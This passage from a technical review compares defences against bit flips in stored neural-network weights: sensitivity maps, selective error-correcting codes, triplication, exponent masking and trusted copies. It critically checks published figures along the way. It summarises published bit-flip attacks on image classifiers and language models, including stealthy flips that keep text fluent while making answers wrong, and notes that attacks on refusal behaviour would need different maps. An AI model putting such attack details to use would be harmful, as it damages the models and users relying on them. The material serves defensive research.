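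A separate control shows that the choice of weights mattered, not just their number. Under 100,000 random sign flips, protecting a random 20% of sign bits barely helped the 16 most vulnerable classifiers, but protecting a much smaller share of large weights preserved much of their accuracy.

*SANAI*'s layer-by-layer probes also agreed fairly well with gradients. When the probes were used to choose which 10% of a ResNet's weights to protect, 76% to 100% of the flips in a 500-flip progressive bit search hit protected weights. At 76%, 120 flips still hit unprotected weights. On ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell to 1.5% even though the code repaired every protected weight, because the remaining flips had corrupted the unprotected ones.

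Galil and colleagues tested 48 classifiers and found that neither magnitude nor the gradient-based scores they borrowed from pruning (deleting weights a network can do without) were consistently better at finding the most damaging weights. Some models withstood flips chosen by magnitude but not flips chosen by curvature, and others did the reverse. The paper's combined score was the most reliable across models. A network that survives flips chosen by one score may therefore still be vulnerable to flips chosen by another.

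### A different goal needs a different map

A ranking of weights based on one set of examples may not hold for an attacker with a different goal. Rahaman and Bhunia tested an attack that uses 30 flips to make a classifier misclassify images of one chosen category as another. The attack succeeded 98.7% of the time on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It still succeeded 97.3% of the time when the top 1% of weights were protected, as ranked by a map computed from images of all categories.

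The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights per category, and the attack on this network acts on one of these rows. Changing a row mostly affects images that belong to its category or resemble it. Only about one image in 1,000 in a mixed ImageNet batch belongs to any given category, so serious damage to that category barely changes the average loss, and its weights get modest scores.

Retraining the network to have fewer high-scoring weights did not fix this on every network. Retraining combined with protection cut the attack's success to between 4% and 5% on the three CIFAR-10 networks, where each category makes up a tenth of the data, but success stayed at 92% and 96% on the two ImageNet ResNets. Rahaman and Bhunia report that scoring each weight by its worst effect on any target category prevents this attack, but the owner then has to decide in advance which targets to consider.

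*SANAI* avoided the problem by using a coarser map. It protects the whole final layer, where 97% of the flips in this kind of attack landed, and this cut the average attack success rate on an ImageNet ResNet-50 from about 98% to about 8%. That layer holds about 8% of the network's weights, far more than a 1% budget would cover. Its experiments also used different category pairs and fewer flips, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

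Attackers can pursue many more goals with language models. *TFL* (2026) scores possible flips with the gradient of the attacker's loss, which measures progress towards the output the attacker wants. A defender who does not know that output cannot compute the same map. The owner of a model that should refuse harmful requests would need a map based on refusals, because general accuracy may depend on different weights.

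The choice of damage measure also matters. SilentStriker, another attack that *SANAI* tested, is designed to keep a model's text fluent while making its answers wrong. It used 160 flips to cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU score from 70% to 37%, while the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 10.9 to 12.3. A defender who scored weights by their effect on perplexity would probably have rated these flips as minor. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* found that the drop in accuracy does not fully describe a flip's effect either, since the pattern of errors across many inputs may also hide or reveal an attack.

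A map of quantized weights leaves out some damaging bits. A quantized model keeps some numbers at higher precision, including its biases, the constants added to each layer's sums. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* flipped one random bit at a time in each group of stored numbers in six convolutional networks and measured the squared change in the networks' raw outputs. A flip in a typical group of biases had 65 to 12,000 times the effect of a flip in a typical group of quantized weights. There are few biases, so protecting them all would add little overhead, but a defender who ranks only INT8 weights will miss them.

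The program that runs the network also has critical bits, which no ranking of the model's weights would include. Yan and colleagues reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps (instructions that determine which code runs next) in a standard mathematics library. Reversing any one of 85 jumps lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50, and another 148 caused crashes or stalls.

### Checking a map with real flips

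The direct way to test a score is to flip the weights it ranks highest and measure the effect. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) used this test on two image classifiers to compare three ways of choosing weights: at random, by magnitude, and by a relevance score computed by tracing a network's output back through its layers.

Rahaman and Bhunia flipped the sign bits of the 1,000 highest-scoring weights in their ResNet-18, and of 1,000 random weights, one at a time. The random flips had no measurable effect. The high-scoring ones raised the loss by 0.0069 on average, and the worst 100 raised it by 0.031 each. The map had therefore identified dangerous weights, but the worst 100 did nearly half of the damage.

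They then asked whether training could make the map look better without making the network safer. One version of the network had a strong penalty on its largest gradients, and another had a limit on outlying weights, which shrinks the step.

| Training | Weights above the original top-1% threshold | Average loss increase, worst 100 flips | Average loss increase, original top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
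| Ordinary | 1.00% | 0.031 | 0.0069 |
| Strong gradient penalty | 0.35% | 0.031 | 0.0062 |
| Limit on outlying weights | 0.13% | 0.012 | 0.0019 |

With the gradient penalty, the map marked about two-thirds fewer weights as dangerous, but flipping the worst ones still did exactly as much damage as before. The network also lost a percentage point of accuracy. Limiting the outliers reduced both the scores and the actual damage.

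Curvature likely explains why a weight's gradient-based score can fall sharply while the damage from changing the weight barely falls. For a weight with a gradient of 0.002 and a curvature of 0.05, a step of 1.28 raises the loss by an estimated 0.0026 from the gradient and 0.041 from the curvature. Cutting the gradient to 0.0007 reduces the score by about two-thirds but lowers the total increase only from 0.0435 to 0.0419.

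A standard attack might not have exposed the problem. With the top 1% of weights protected, 200 flips chosen by progressive bit search cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 26%, while the network with the gradient penalty stayed at 93%. Without protection, ten flips cut the penalised network's accuracy to 26% and the ordinary network's to 41%. These are single runs, but progressive bit search uses gradients to shortlist weights, so smaller gradients could cause it to miss dangerous ones. Smaller gradients would not affect an attacker who ranked weights by magnitude.

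Even real flips are better at exposing a map's false alarms than at finding dangerous weights it ranks low. Flipping the 1,000 top-ranked weights can show that some of them are harmless. Finding dangerous weights with low ranks requires flipping low-ranked weights, and random sampling is a weak way to do that. If 1,000 random flips all prove harmless, that result would be unsurprising even if up to about 0.3% of the weights were dangerous. In an 11-million-weight ResNet-18, that would be more than 30,000 weights.

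A defender can therefore trust an attacker's map to identify a dangerous weight once a real bit flip has confirmed the damage. The map is a much weaker reason to leave other weights unprotected, because it reflects one number format, one set of examples and one goal. An owner who has to choose which weights to protect should compute several kinds of scores for the model as stored, combine them, and include the biases and the outputs that matter most. The most informative check is then to protect the chosen weights and attack the rest, using at least one attack that does not rank weights the way the defender did.

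## How does error correction on selected weights work?

Once an owner has decided which weights to protect, an error-correcting code can restore them exactly. Protecting only selected weights makes it practical to use strong codes, which have more check bits than data bits. *SANAI* protects the high bits of the most fragile layers and overwrites the low bits of the least fragile layers with the check bits, so the model takes up no more memory than before.

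### Choosing layers and bits

*SANAI* selects whole layers with the rankings described in the previous section, though it ranks a language model's layers by magnitude when testing random errors. It protects about 20% of the weights in most networks trained on CIFAR-10, and about 40% in ImageNet networks and in language models under random errors.

Within those layers the code covers only the top three to five bit planes (a bit plane is all the bits at one position, such as all the sign bits). By the estimate that attributed 94% of the possible damage to a weight's top four bits, the top three account for 88%. With three planes covered, the largest change a single unprotected flip can make to the integer is 16. Covering a fourth plane halves that to 8. The fourth plane raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.5% to 80.9% with 12% of the bits wrong, but it made almost no difference to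 ResNet-18.

### A code that repairs twelve errors

The Hamming code described earlier can locate one error because the numbers of the failed checks add up to the error's position. If two bits are wrong, the checks give only a combination of the two positions, which many other pairs share. A BCH code adds a second set of checks based on the cubes of the positions.

An example with ordinary numbers shows why this helps. Two positions that add up to 10 could be 3 and 7, or 4 and 6. If their cubes add up to 370, they must be 3 and 7, because the cubes of 4 and 6 add up to 280. The real code uses a special arithmetic on 7-bit numbers. Repairing each further error takes about seven more check bits.

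The main code in *SANAI* stores 88 check bits for every 48 data bits and can repair 12 errors. The 48 data bits come from 16 weights when three planes are protected, or from 12 weights when four are. A lighter code stores 32 check bits for every 96 data bits and repairs four errors.

The weight from the first section is stored as 37, or 00100101. With three protected planes, it contributes its top three bits, 001, to its codeword. If its sign bit flips, memory holds 10100101, or −91. When the computer reads the weight, the decoder finds the wrong bit and restores 001. It then attaches the other five bits from memory, 00101, and the weight is 37 again. If one of those five bits had also flipped, that smaller error would remain.

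### Hiding the check bits in other weights

Each protected weight needs 3 × 88/48 = 5.5 check bits when the code covers three planes. Each unprotected weight, which the paper calls a carrier, can store check bits in its lowest five bits.

Suppose a carrier is stored as 85 (01010101) and must hold the check bits 11110. The nearest integer ending in those bits is 94 (01011110), so the weight moves by nine steps. Away from the ends of the range, it moves at most 16 steps, about an eighth of the largest weight in its layer. *SANAI* gives the maximum as half a step, but that can only be true when each weight holds a single bit.

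These changes are much larger than rounding errors, but they seem to do little harm. With no memory errors, the protected CIFAR networks matched the accuracy of the original INT8 networks to two decimal places. The check bits are stored in the layers that tolerate errors best, and at 19% coverage only about a quarter of the weights in those layers hold them.

A secret key determines how the carriers encode the check bits, so anyone without the key reads noise. When 3% of the bits in the protected layers were wrong, a ResNet-18 kept 94.7% accuracy with the right key and 44.6% with a wrong one. *SANAI* presents this as a light protection against piracy, because a thief without the key could not correct bit errors in a copied model. It does not stop a thief who runs the copy on reliable memory, where there are no such errors to correct.

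Updating a model could overwrite the hidden check bits. To test this, the researchers trained two protected ResNets on CIFAR-10 for ten more passes through the data. At the two lower learning rates, every check bit survived. Training for a new task would be a harder test, because these networks had already learned CIFAR-10 and more training on it was unlikely to change their weights much.

### Why coverage stops at about 48%

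More coverage means more check bits and fewer carriers to hold them. If $\rho$ is the protected share of the weights, the check bits fit only when

$$5.5\,\rho \le 5\,(1-\rho), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho \le \frac{5}{10.5} \approx 48\% .$$

This ceiling applies to three protected planes. With four planes, each protected weight needs 7.3 check bits, and the ceiling drops to about 41%. With five, it drops to about 35%. *SANAI* uses 40% coverage with four planes for language models, which is just under the ceiling. For the image classifier ViT-B/16, it uses 43.5% coverage with five planes, which exceeds the ceiling.

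Any check bits that do not fit go into the low bits of the protected layers, where memory errors can corrupt them. Wider coverage can therefore reduce accuracy. In one ResNet-18 at a 6% error rate, raising coverage from 24.8% to 56.5% lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 79.1%. In another run, with 52.8% coverage, accuracy stayed at 95%, apparently because the errors did not affect the check bits.

Networks stored at lower precision have less room to hide check bits. According to *SANAI*, a 4-bit network would need check bits equal to about 70% of its stored bits, but its carriers have room for only about 18%. A 6-bit ResNet-18 still reached 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a 12% error rate.

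### How often does a codeword fail?

Suppose each bit has the same probability $p$ of being wrong, independently of the others, and the check bits arrive intact. A codeword then has 48 bits that can go wrong, and the repair fails if more than 12 of them do:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{i=13}^{48} \binom{48}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{48-i} .$$

Each term is the probability of exactly $i$ errors. The last column of the table shows the result for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where 19.3% coverage is about 135,000 codewords.

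| Bit error rate | Average errors per codeword | Probability of failure | Expected failures in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.4 | 1.1 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 0.0002 |
| 6% | 2.9 | 3.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.5 |
| 12% | 5.8 | 0.0035 | 470 |
| 20% | 9.6 | 0.15 | 20,000 |

*SANAI* reports a failure probability of 1.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> for a 3% error rate. This must be a mistake, because it is higher than the paper's figure for a 6% error rate, and the formula gives a value about 100,000 times smaller.

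The other values fit the measured accuracy well. At 6%, the decoder should usually repair the whole protected part of the network, and accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 95.1% without errors. At 12%, a few hundred of the 135,000 codewords fail, and accuracy was 93.1%. At 20%, about one codeword in seven fails, and accuracy fell to 44%.

A weaker code fails at much lower error rates. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 23% of its weights protected, accuracy at a 6% error rate was 80.7% with the twelve-error code and 2.6% with the four-error code. The four-error code has 96 data bits per codeword, and at that error rate 5.8 of them are wrong on average, so most codewords contain more errors than the code can correct. It is therefore hard to explain another result in the paper, in which the same network kept 79.9% accuracy with the four-error code at the same error rate and only 10% of its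 weights protected.

### Image classifiers under random errors

The researchers tested ten image classifiers. These five results include the two largest losses at a 12% error rate among the INT8 networks quantized after training.

| Network and data | Weights protected | Accuracy without errors | With 6% of bits wrong | With 12% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 19.3% | 95.1% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
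| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 20.0% | 90.2% | 89.9% | 89.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 30.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 40.9% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 43.5% | 85.6% | 85.3% | 77.9% |

Without protection, the first network's accuracy had fallen to chance level by an 8% error rate, and every ImageNet network was below 1% accuracy at a 12% error rate. The ImageNet figures are more useful for comparing protected with unprotected networks than as absolute scores. *SANAI* reports 76.1% accuracy for an undamaged ResNet-18 with public weights, while Galil and colleagues list 69.8% for the public ResNet-18, so the two papers may have used different test images.

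The share of weights that needs protection also depends on how the network was trained for 8-bit storage. In one ResNet-18, the layer scales were learned during training instead of being set afterwards. With 19% of its weights protected, the network's accuracy fell to 27.4% at a 12% error rate. Protecting twice as many weights brought accuracy back to 85.8%.

### Language models under random errors

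For language models, the researchers measured perplexity on ordinary text and scores on the MMLU exam. All four models below had 40% coverage and four protected planes.

| Model | MMLU without errors | MMLU at 3% | MMLU at 6% | Perplexity without errors | Perplexity at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 58.5% | 56.5% | 54.3% | 11.81 | 11.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.4% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 10.36 | 10.74 |
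| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.9% | 70.1% | 51.9% | 7.72 | 7.72 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.5% | 64.2% | 57.6% | not reported | not reported |

Unprotected models scored about 25% on MMLU, the chance level, at every error rate tested, so the protection is valuable. But even with protection, Qwen2.5-7B lost 26 points at a 6% error rate, although its perplexity did not change. The claim in the paper's abstract that accuracy stays within about one percentage point of normal up to a 12% error rate therefore does not hold for MMLU.

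*SANAI* attributes the gap to where the check bits were stored. The perplexity runs kept them free of errors, while the MMLU runs put some of them in the protected layers, where they were exposed to errors. This is plausible, but none of the MMLU runs with random errors kept the check bits free of errors, so the paper does not rule out that perplexity misses some of the damage.

In their tests, the researchers also neither damaged nor protected the matrices that turn words into numbers at the start of a language model (the embeddings) or those that turn numbers back into words at the end. Yet Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* that embeddings were the most sensitive part of GPT-2, a small language model. A thousand random bit flips in the embeddings lowered its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews from 92.7% to 88.3%. The same number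 in the MLP layers, which process each word separately, lowered it only to 92.2%.

### What if errors reach the check bits?

The standard tests in *SANAI* put errors only in the protected layers and leave the carriers error-free. The results depend heavily on this assumption. The code needs 77 of its 88 stored check bits (the rest look like padding), so if errors can occur anywhere, 125 bits per codeword can go wrong instead of 48, but the code can still correct only 12 errors. At a 6% error rate, a codeword's probability of failure rises from 3.4 in a million to about 4 in 100. At 12%, an average codeword contains 15 errors, and about three-quarters of codewords should fail.

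The error-free check bits also explain why many of the protected networks still did well at a 12% error rate. The paper's rule is that a code works while the error rate stays below the share of bits it can correct, which is 12/127, or 9.4%, for this code. But when only the data bits can have errors, that share is 12/48, or 25%.

The researchers dropped the assumption only in the previous section's ResNet-18 experiment, where accuracy was 93.9% at a 6% error rate. At a 12% error rate, accuracy was 89.3% when the secret key scattered each codeword's check bits across the carriers, and 78.8% when the check bits were placed in order. The unprotected network had 10.8% accuracy.

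According to the paper, scattering keeps the number of errors in each codeword within the code's limit. But independent random errors are already scattered, so rearranging the check bits should not change the average of 15 errors per codeword. The result at 12% is encouraging but unexplained, and it comes from one small network.

*SANAI* defends the assumption by describing errors from low voltage and Rowhammer as localized. An owner could also keep the carriers in more reliable memory, but they make up roughly 60 to 80% of the model in most of these tests. An owner with that much reliable memory would have less need to hide check bits in the weights.

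### Codes that treat every layer alike

Earlier schemes also store check bits inside the weights, but they apply one rule to every layer and keep the check bits next to the data they protect. The simplest, weight nulling, sets a damaged weight to zero. The strongest, E3-CODE-H, comes from a 2026 paper that shares two authors with *SANAI*.

The comparison uses errors that arrive in bursts, at an overall rate of 6%. The two papers started from networks with different accuracies (82% and 95% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10), so the fair measure is the share of its original accuracy that each network kept. Averaged over eight networks, it was 1% for weight nulling, 58% for a scheme that adapts its parity to each weight's value, 72% for the basic version of E3-CODE, 94% for E3-CODE-H and 97% for *SANAI*. The published accuracies give these shares for each network:

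| Network and data | E3-CODE-H, all layers alike | Selected layers only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 95.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 96.7% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 98.2% | 97.2% |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 91.6% | 99.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 83.1% | 91.3% |

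The selective code's advantage came almost entirely from MobileNet-V2 and EfficientNet-B0, two compact networks designed for small devices. It did slightly worse on both ImageNet ResNets.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing fragile layers. In the older schemes, a burst that hits a weight can also damage that weight's check bits, while the selective code stores its check bits in layers that the test keeps free of errors. A fairer test would expose the check bits of both kinds of code to errors equally.

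### Published attacks

A deliberate attack flips far fewer bits than these random errors, but it can concentrate the flips in a few codewords. *SANAI* ran several published attacks that chose which bits to flip without accounting for the error-correcting code. The first was a progressive bit search with 500 flips, against classifiers with 10% of their weights protected.

| Network and data | Before the attack | After the attack, unprotected | After the attack, protected |
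|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 10.1% | 94.9% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 35.0% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 75.8% | 0.9% | 75.8% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 9.9% | 64.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | 10.0% | 10.3% |

The ResNets used the four-error code, and their recovery depended on a secret arrangement that places neighbouring weights in different codewords. The two compact networks did worse, even with the twelve-error code. EfficientNet-B0 got no measurable benefit. None of its codewords had more errors than the code could correct, so the damage must have come from weights outside the protected set.

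The number of flips matters for the same reason. The earlier result for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where accuracy fell to 1.5% despite perfect repair, came from 500 flips. With 250 flips, the same protected network kept 50.6% accuracy, and with 100 flips it kept 75.4%, close to its normal 76.1%.

For language models, the code with four protected planes is guaranteed to correct any number of sign-bit flips in the protected layers, as long as the attacker flips no other bits. Each codeword covers 12 weights and can repair 12 errors, and flipping only sign bits causes at most one error per weight. In one test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AttentionBreaker attack flipped 1,018,082 sign bits and reduced the MMLU score to 24.4%. The decoder restored every weight, and the score returned to 71.0%.

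The guarantee does not cover an attacker who flips a second bit in some of the weights. It also does not help if the attacked layer is unprotected, as happened with this model at 20% coverage, when the ranking left out the crucial matrix.

The code also restored the model's original score after the 160-flip SilentStriker attack described earlier. However, *SANAI* used 60% coverage for this test, well above the 41% that fits in clean carriers, so the extra check bits had to share memory with the protected data. This sharing is harmless when only 160 bits are wrong, but the MMLU results under random errors suggest that it would be harmful at high error rates.

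### Protecting only the sign bits

A simpler scheme protects only the sign bit of each chosen weight. Galil and colleagues propose either encoding the sign bits of the most critical weights with an error-correcting code or storing several copies of each bit and taking a majority vote. Storing two extra copies of 1% of the sign bits would add only 0.06% to the size of a model with 32-bit weights, plus the space needed to record which weights they belong to.

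In their test with 100,000 random sign flips on 16 networks, described in the previous section, they protected the sign bits of the largest 1% to 20% of weights. With 1% protected, about 99,000 of the flips still took effect, so the accuracy the networks kept shows that the protected bits included many of the most dangerous ones.

An attacker who plans which bits to flip would look for the most damaging ones among the unprotected 99%. The paper tested only one planned attack, which stopped at ten flips.

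A defence that covers only sign bits would not correct flips in the exponent bits, which an attacker can also target when weights are stored in floating point. Galil and colleagues compared ten sign flips with ten flips of the top exponent bit in several unprotected networks. ResNet-18 lost 71% of its accuracy to the sign flips and 99.9% to the exponent flips, while EfficientNet-B0 lost 96% to the sign flips and 37% to the exponent flips. In three language models, one well-chosen exponent flip reduced accuracy on mathematics problems to zero. One random exponent flip reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%.

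### Holding the top exponent bit at zero

The top exponent bit is unusually easy to protect because its correct value is almost always the same. In a 32-bit floating-point number, it is 0 whenever the number lies between −2 and 2, and trained weights rarely fall outside that range. Chen and colleagues found only 1,445 exceptions among 124 million weights in a version of GPT-2.

The FlipGuard defence keeps the magnitude of every weight just under 2 during fine-tuning. When the model runs, the computer sets the top exponent bit of every weight to 0, regardless of the value stored in memory. This repairs the bit without check bits or a decoder, and it protects every weight equally. FlipGuard relies on a sensitivity map that ranks bit positions, so it doesn't need to identify which weights matter.

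FlipGuard also fine-tunes the model on randomly corrupted copies of its weights to teach it to give similar answers despite errors. One experiment tested the two parts separately, using GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews. GPT-2's accuracy was 92.7% without errors.

| Error rate | No defence | Top exponent bit held at 0 | With fine-tuning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81.3% | 84.3% | 85.9% |
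| 1% | 75.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| 5% | 66.3% | 74.2% | 76.6% |
| 10% | 60.8% | 71.6% | 74.1% |

Errors at a 1% rate caused a 17-point loss, and holding the exponent bit at 0 recovered less than three of those points. This is surprisingly little, given that Chen and colleagues identify that bit as the most damaging.

The unprotected results are surprising too. FlipGuard's algorithm picks a share of the weights and flips one random bit in each. At a rate of 1%, that is 1.2 million weights, and about 39,000 of the flips should hit the top exponent bit. Most of those weights would become many orders of magnitude too large, so GPT-2 should have failed completely instead of scoring 75.6%. If the tests followed this algorithm, the simulation may have limited the damage in a way the paper does not explain.

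The SECDED results are also doubtful. For BERT, another small language model, SECDED raised accuracy on the same task only from 76.1% to 78.6% at a 1% error rate, while the full FlipGuard defence reached 85.4%. But if one weight in a hundred has a single wrong bit, two errors rarely fall in the same 64-bit block, so SECDED should repair about 99% of the errors. The paper's figures are therefore weak evidence of how much the exponent mask helps, although the reason for using it is sound.

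Chen and colleagues tested only random errors. An attacker who knows about the mask can flip other bits, some of which can ruin a model. For example, Guo and colleagues ruined models by flipping single bits, and those flips did not rely on the enormous values that the mask prevents.

### Correcting the bits that an attack finds

The most direct way to turn an attack into a defence is to run it and protect the bits it chooses. *FlipLLM* (Khalil and Hoque, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to find bits that cause damage when flipped in language models and in multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It proposes protecting those bits with error correction.

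Protecting only the bits that an attack flipped takes very few check bits. It also selects bits by the damage that flipping them together causes, which a ranking of single weights can miss. But correcting those bits will always undo that attack, as long as the code can handle the number of errors. A harder test is to protect them and run the search again on the rest of the model. If the search finds another small set that does as much damage, the owner has to protect that set too, and the number of rounds needed determines how much of the model the code must eventually cover.

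## Can important weights be copied, or their work spread over others?

The simplest way to protect a weight is to store it several times and compare the copies. This needs no decoder, unlike the error-correcting codes in the previous section, but it takes a lot of memory. Two newer defences don't use copies. Rotated Robustness spreads the influence of dangerous weights over many others, and ObfusBFA moves the weights so that an attacker's flips miss them.

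### Two copies or three

Suppose a computer stores the weight 37 twice, as 00100101, and the sign bit flips in one copy. The computer can detect the error because the copies now differ, but it can't tell whether the right value is 37 or −91. *MILR* (2020) points out that the lack of a third copy prevents a repair. With three copies, the computer can take a majority vote on each bit, a method called triple modular redundancy.

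Voting on each bit works better than voting on whole numbers. If one copy has a wrong sign bit and another has a wrong lowest bit, no two copies match, but every position still has two correct bits and the vote returns 37. The vote fails only when the same bit is wrong in at least two copies. If each bit has an independent probability $p$ of being wrong, this happens with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3 .$$

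At an error rate of 1%, the vote leaves 0.03% of bits wrong. At 6%, it leaves about 1% wrong.

Copying uses space less efficiently than a strong error-correcting code. Storing three copies adds 200% to the size of the protected data, while the code in *SANAI* that corrects up to twelve errors per block adds 183%. If 6% of all stored bits are wrong, 39% of 48-bit blocks still contain at least one wrong bit after a majority vote among the copies, compared with about 4% under that code. However, a block that the code fails to correct usually contains several wrong bits.

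### The cost of three copies

Two extra copies of a share $f$ of the weights add $2f$ to the size of the model. A model with seven billion INT8 weights takes up 7 gigabytes, which gives these totals:

| Share of weights triplicated | Extra storage | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7.14 GB |
| 10% | 20% | 8.4 GB |
| 100% | 200% | 21 GB |

The computer also needs a list of which weights have copies. In this model, 1% is 70 million weights, and a full address for each takes 33 bits, so the addresses would need about 290 megabytes, twice as much as the copies. Storing the distance from one protected weight to the next takes only about a byte per weight, and copying whole channels or layers makes the list's size negligible. The list needs protection too, because a wrong entry could make the computer apply the vote to the wrong weight.

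### When copies fail together

Voting relies on errors striking the copies separately. If the owner makes the copies from a weight that has already changed, all three hold the same wrong value. A single burst of errors may also corrupt copies in neighbouring memory cells. If the computer compares the copies only when it loads the model, it misses later flips, just as a checksum at startup does.

An attacker has to flip the same bit in two of the three copies, so a ten-flip attack becomes a twenty-flip attack. With Rowhammer, the attack becomes more than twice as hard, because only some bits can be flipped and the attacker needs ones that can be flipped in two copies. On the A6000 graphics card with error correction off, GPUThor could flip about 13 bits in every million. At that rate, if the three copies sit in unrelated places, the chance that a particular bit can be flipped in at least two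 of them is about 5 in 10 billion. This protection is weaker if the attacker can influence where the copies are stored, and it disappears if the attacker can write to memory freely.

Galil and colleagues propose copying the most critical sign bits and argue that an attacker would then have to corrupt most of the copies at once. They did not test this, because their experiments treated the protected bits as unchangeable.

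### Systems from before 2025

Early designs dealt with random faults, especially from radiation. *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed keeping three copies of the parameters that a single wrong bit could most easily ruin. *HarDNN* (2020) instead duplicates the filters (groups of weights that detect one feature) whose outputs are most vulnerable. If the two copies' outputs differ, the wider system responds. The network can start on the next layer before the comparison finishes, which saves time.

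Two copies can sometimes be enough to correct an error if the plausible range of outputs is known. In *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning*, Ahmadilivani, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) score each channel of an image classifier by how strongly its weights affect the gap between the top category and the others. They duplicate the highest-scoring channels and record the normal range of every channel's output on the training data. If only one of the two outputs is in range, the network uses that one. If both are in range but differ, it uses the smaller, because these networks tolerate small values better. If neither is in range, it uses zero.

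Without the ranges, duplication and triplication protected AlexNet, an older image classifier, about equally well, and duplication needed half the extra memory. But both worked only when they covered every channel. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, AlexNet's weights contain about 69,000 wrong bits, and accuracy still fell sharply when 90 or 95% of channels were covered.

The range checks made partial coverage workable and provided most of the protection. With no duplicated channels, they kept the accuracy loss below 4% on three classifiers, at error rates far above those at which the unprotected networks had lost about a quarter or more of their accuracy. Duplicating 15% of the channels then reduced the remaining losses by 17 to 38%, or at most about one and a half percentage points, and made the networks 6.7 to 12% slower.

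Sensitivity can also vary with the size of a network. *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications* (2024) applies FKeras, a tool that scores every bit of every weight, to networks for a chip exposed to radiation. In the small, less accurate network, flipping any weight bit made the results worse. In the large one, only 6% of the bits were sensitive, so triplicating just those would add 12% to the weight storage, compared with 200% for triplicating every bit. But the large network has more bits, so with this protection it would need less storage than the fully triplicated small one only if it were less than about 2.7 times as big.

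### Choosing what to triplicate by relevance

*Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* stores three copies of the 1% of weights with the highest relevance scores. Working back from the network's output, it divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

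Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to that neuron, and $z_j$ is the sum of these contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 4 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and 1.

On AlexNet with handwritten digits, triplicating the most relevant 1% of weights kept the loss of accuracy to 2% or less. Accuracy fell below 30% when the largest 1% were triplicated instead, and lower still with a random 1%. To keep the loss within 5% at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, selection by magnitude needed 21% extra storage for AlexNet and 16% for VGG-16, while selection by relevance reportedly needed 1%. Two extra copies of 1% of the weights would take 2%, so the 1% figure seems to count only one of them.

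The comparison may favour relevance for two reasons. First, in the algorithm as printed, the simulated errors hit the same high-relevance weights that the method has just triplicated. If the experiments did the same, the relevance method would be almost guaranteed to win. Second, the algorithm always flips the second-highest exponent bit. In an ordinary weight this bit is 1, so the flip divides the weight by 2<sup>64</sup> and in effect deletes it. A score that measures how much a weight contributes should predict the effect of deleting it, but this is weak evidence that it predicts the effect of flipping the top exponent bit, which makes a weight enormous.

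### Comparing weights with a trusted copy

Two copies are enough if the owner knows which one is correct. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to graphics processors in cars, drones and satellites. The weights are stored in ordinary graphics memory, and the host computer keeps a second copy that the system assumes to be intact. After each layer runs, the system sends that layer's weights back to the host and compares them with the second copy while the next layer runs. If they differ, it restarts from the faulty layer.

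This comparison covers every weight equally. The system uses sensitivity to decide where to put the numbers that pass between layers, which have no second copy. Some processors have a few megabytes of especially reliable memory, but running a whole model there would be more than 1,000 times slower, so the system reserves that memory for calculations with many vulnerable bits. It checks other values against known ranges or recalculates them on the host.

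The tested models kept their accuracy under about 4,000 random bit flips and ran less than 9% slower. Zheng and colleagues did not design the system to stop attackers. Someone who could alter the host's copy would defeat the comparison. The comparison would also miss a bit that flips and changes back before the check.

Reliable hardware can also protect important weights without copying them. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a paper on AI chips for satellites, describes an earlier design by Choi and colleagues that assigns the most sensitive weights to a chip's most reliable arithmetic units and the rest to less reliable ones.

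### Why one weight can ruin a language model

Copying leaves a dangerous weight as dangerous as before and tries to undo any damage to it. *Rotated Robustness* makes each weight less dangerous instead. Its starting point is that a layer multiplies its weights by incoming numbers called activations. If a flip changes a weight by $\Delta w$ and that weight multiplies an activation $x$, the layer's output changes by

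$$\Delta y = x\,\Delta w .$$

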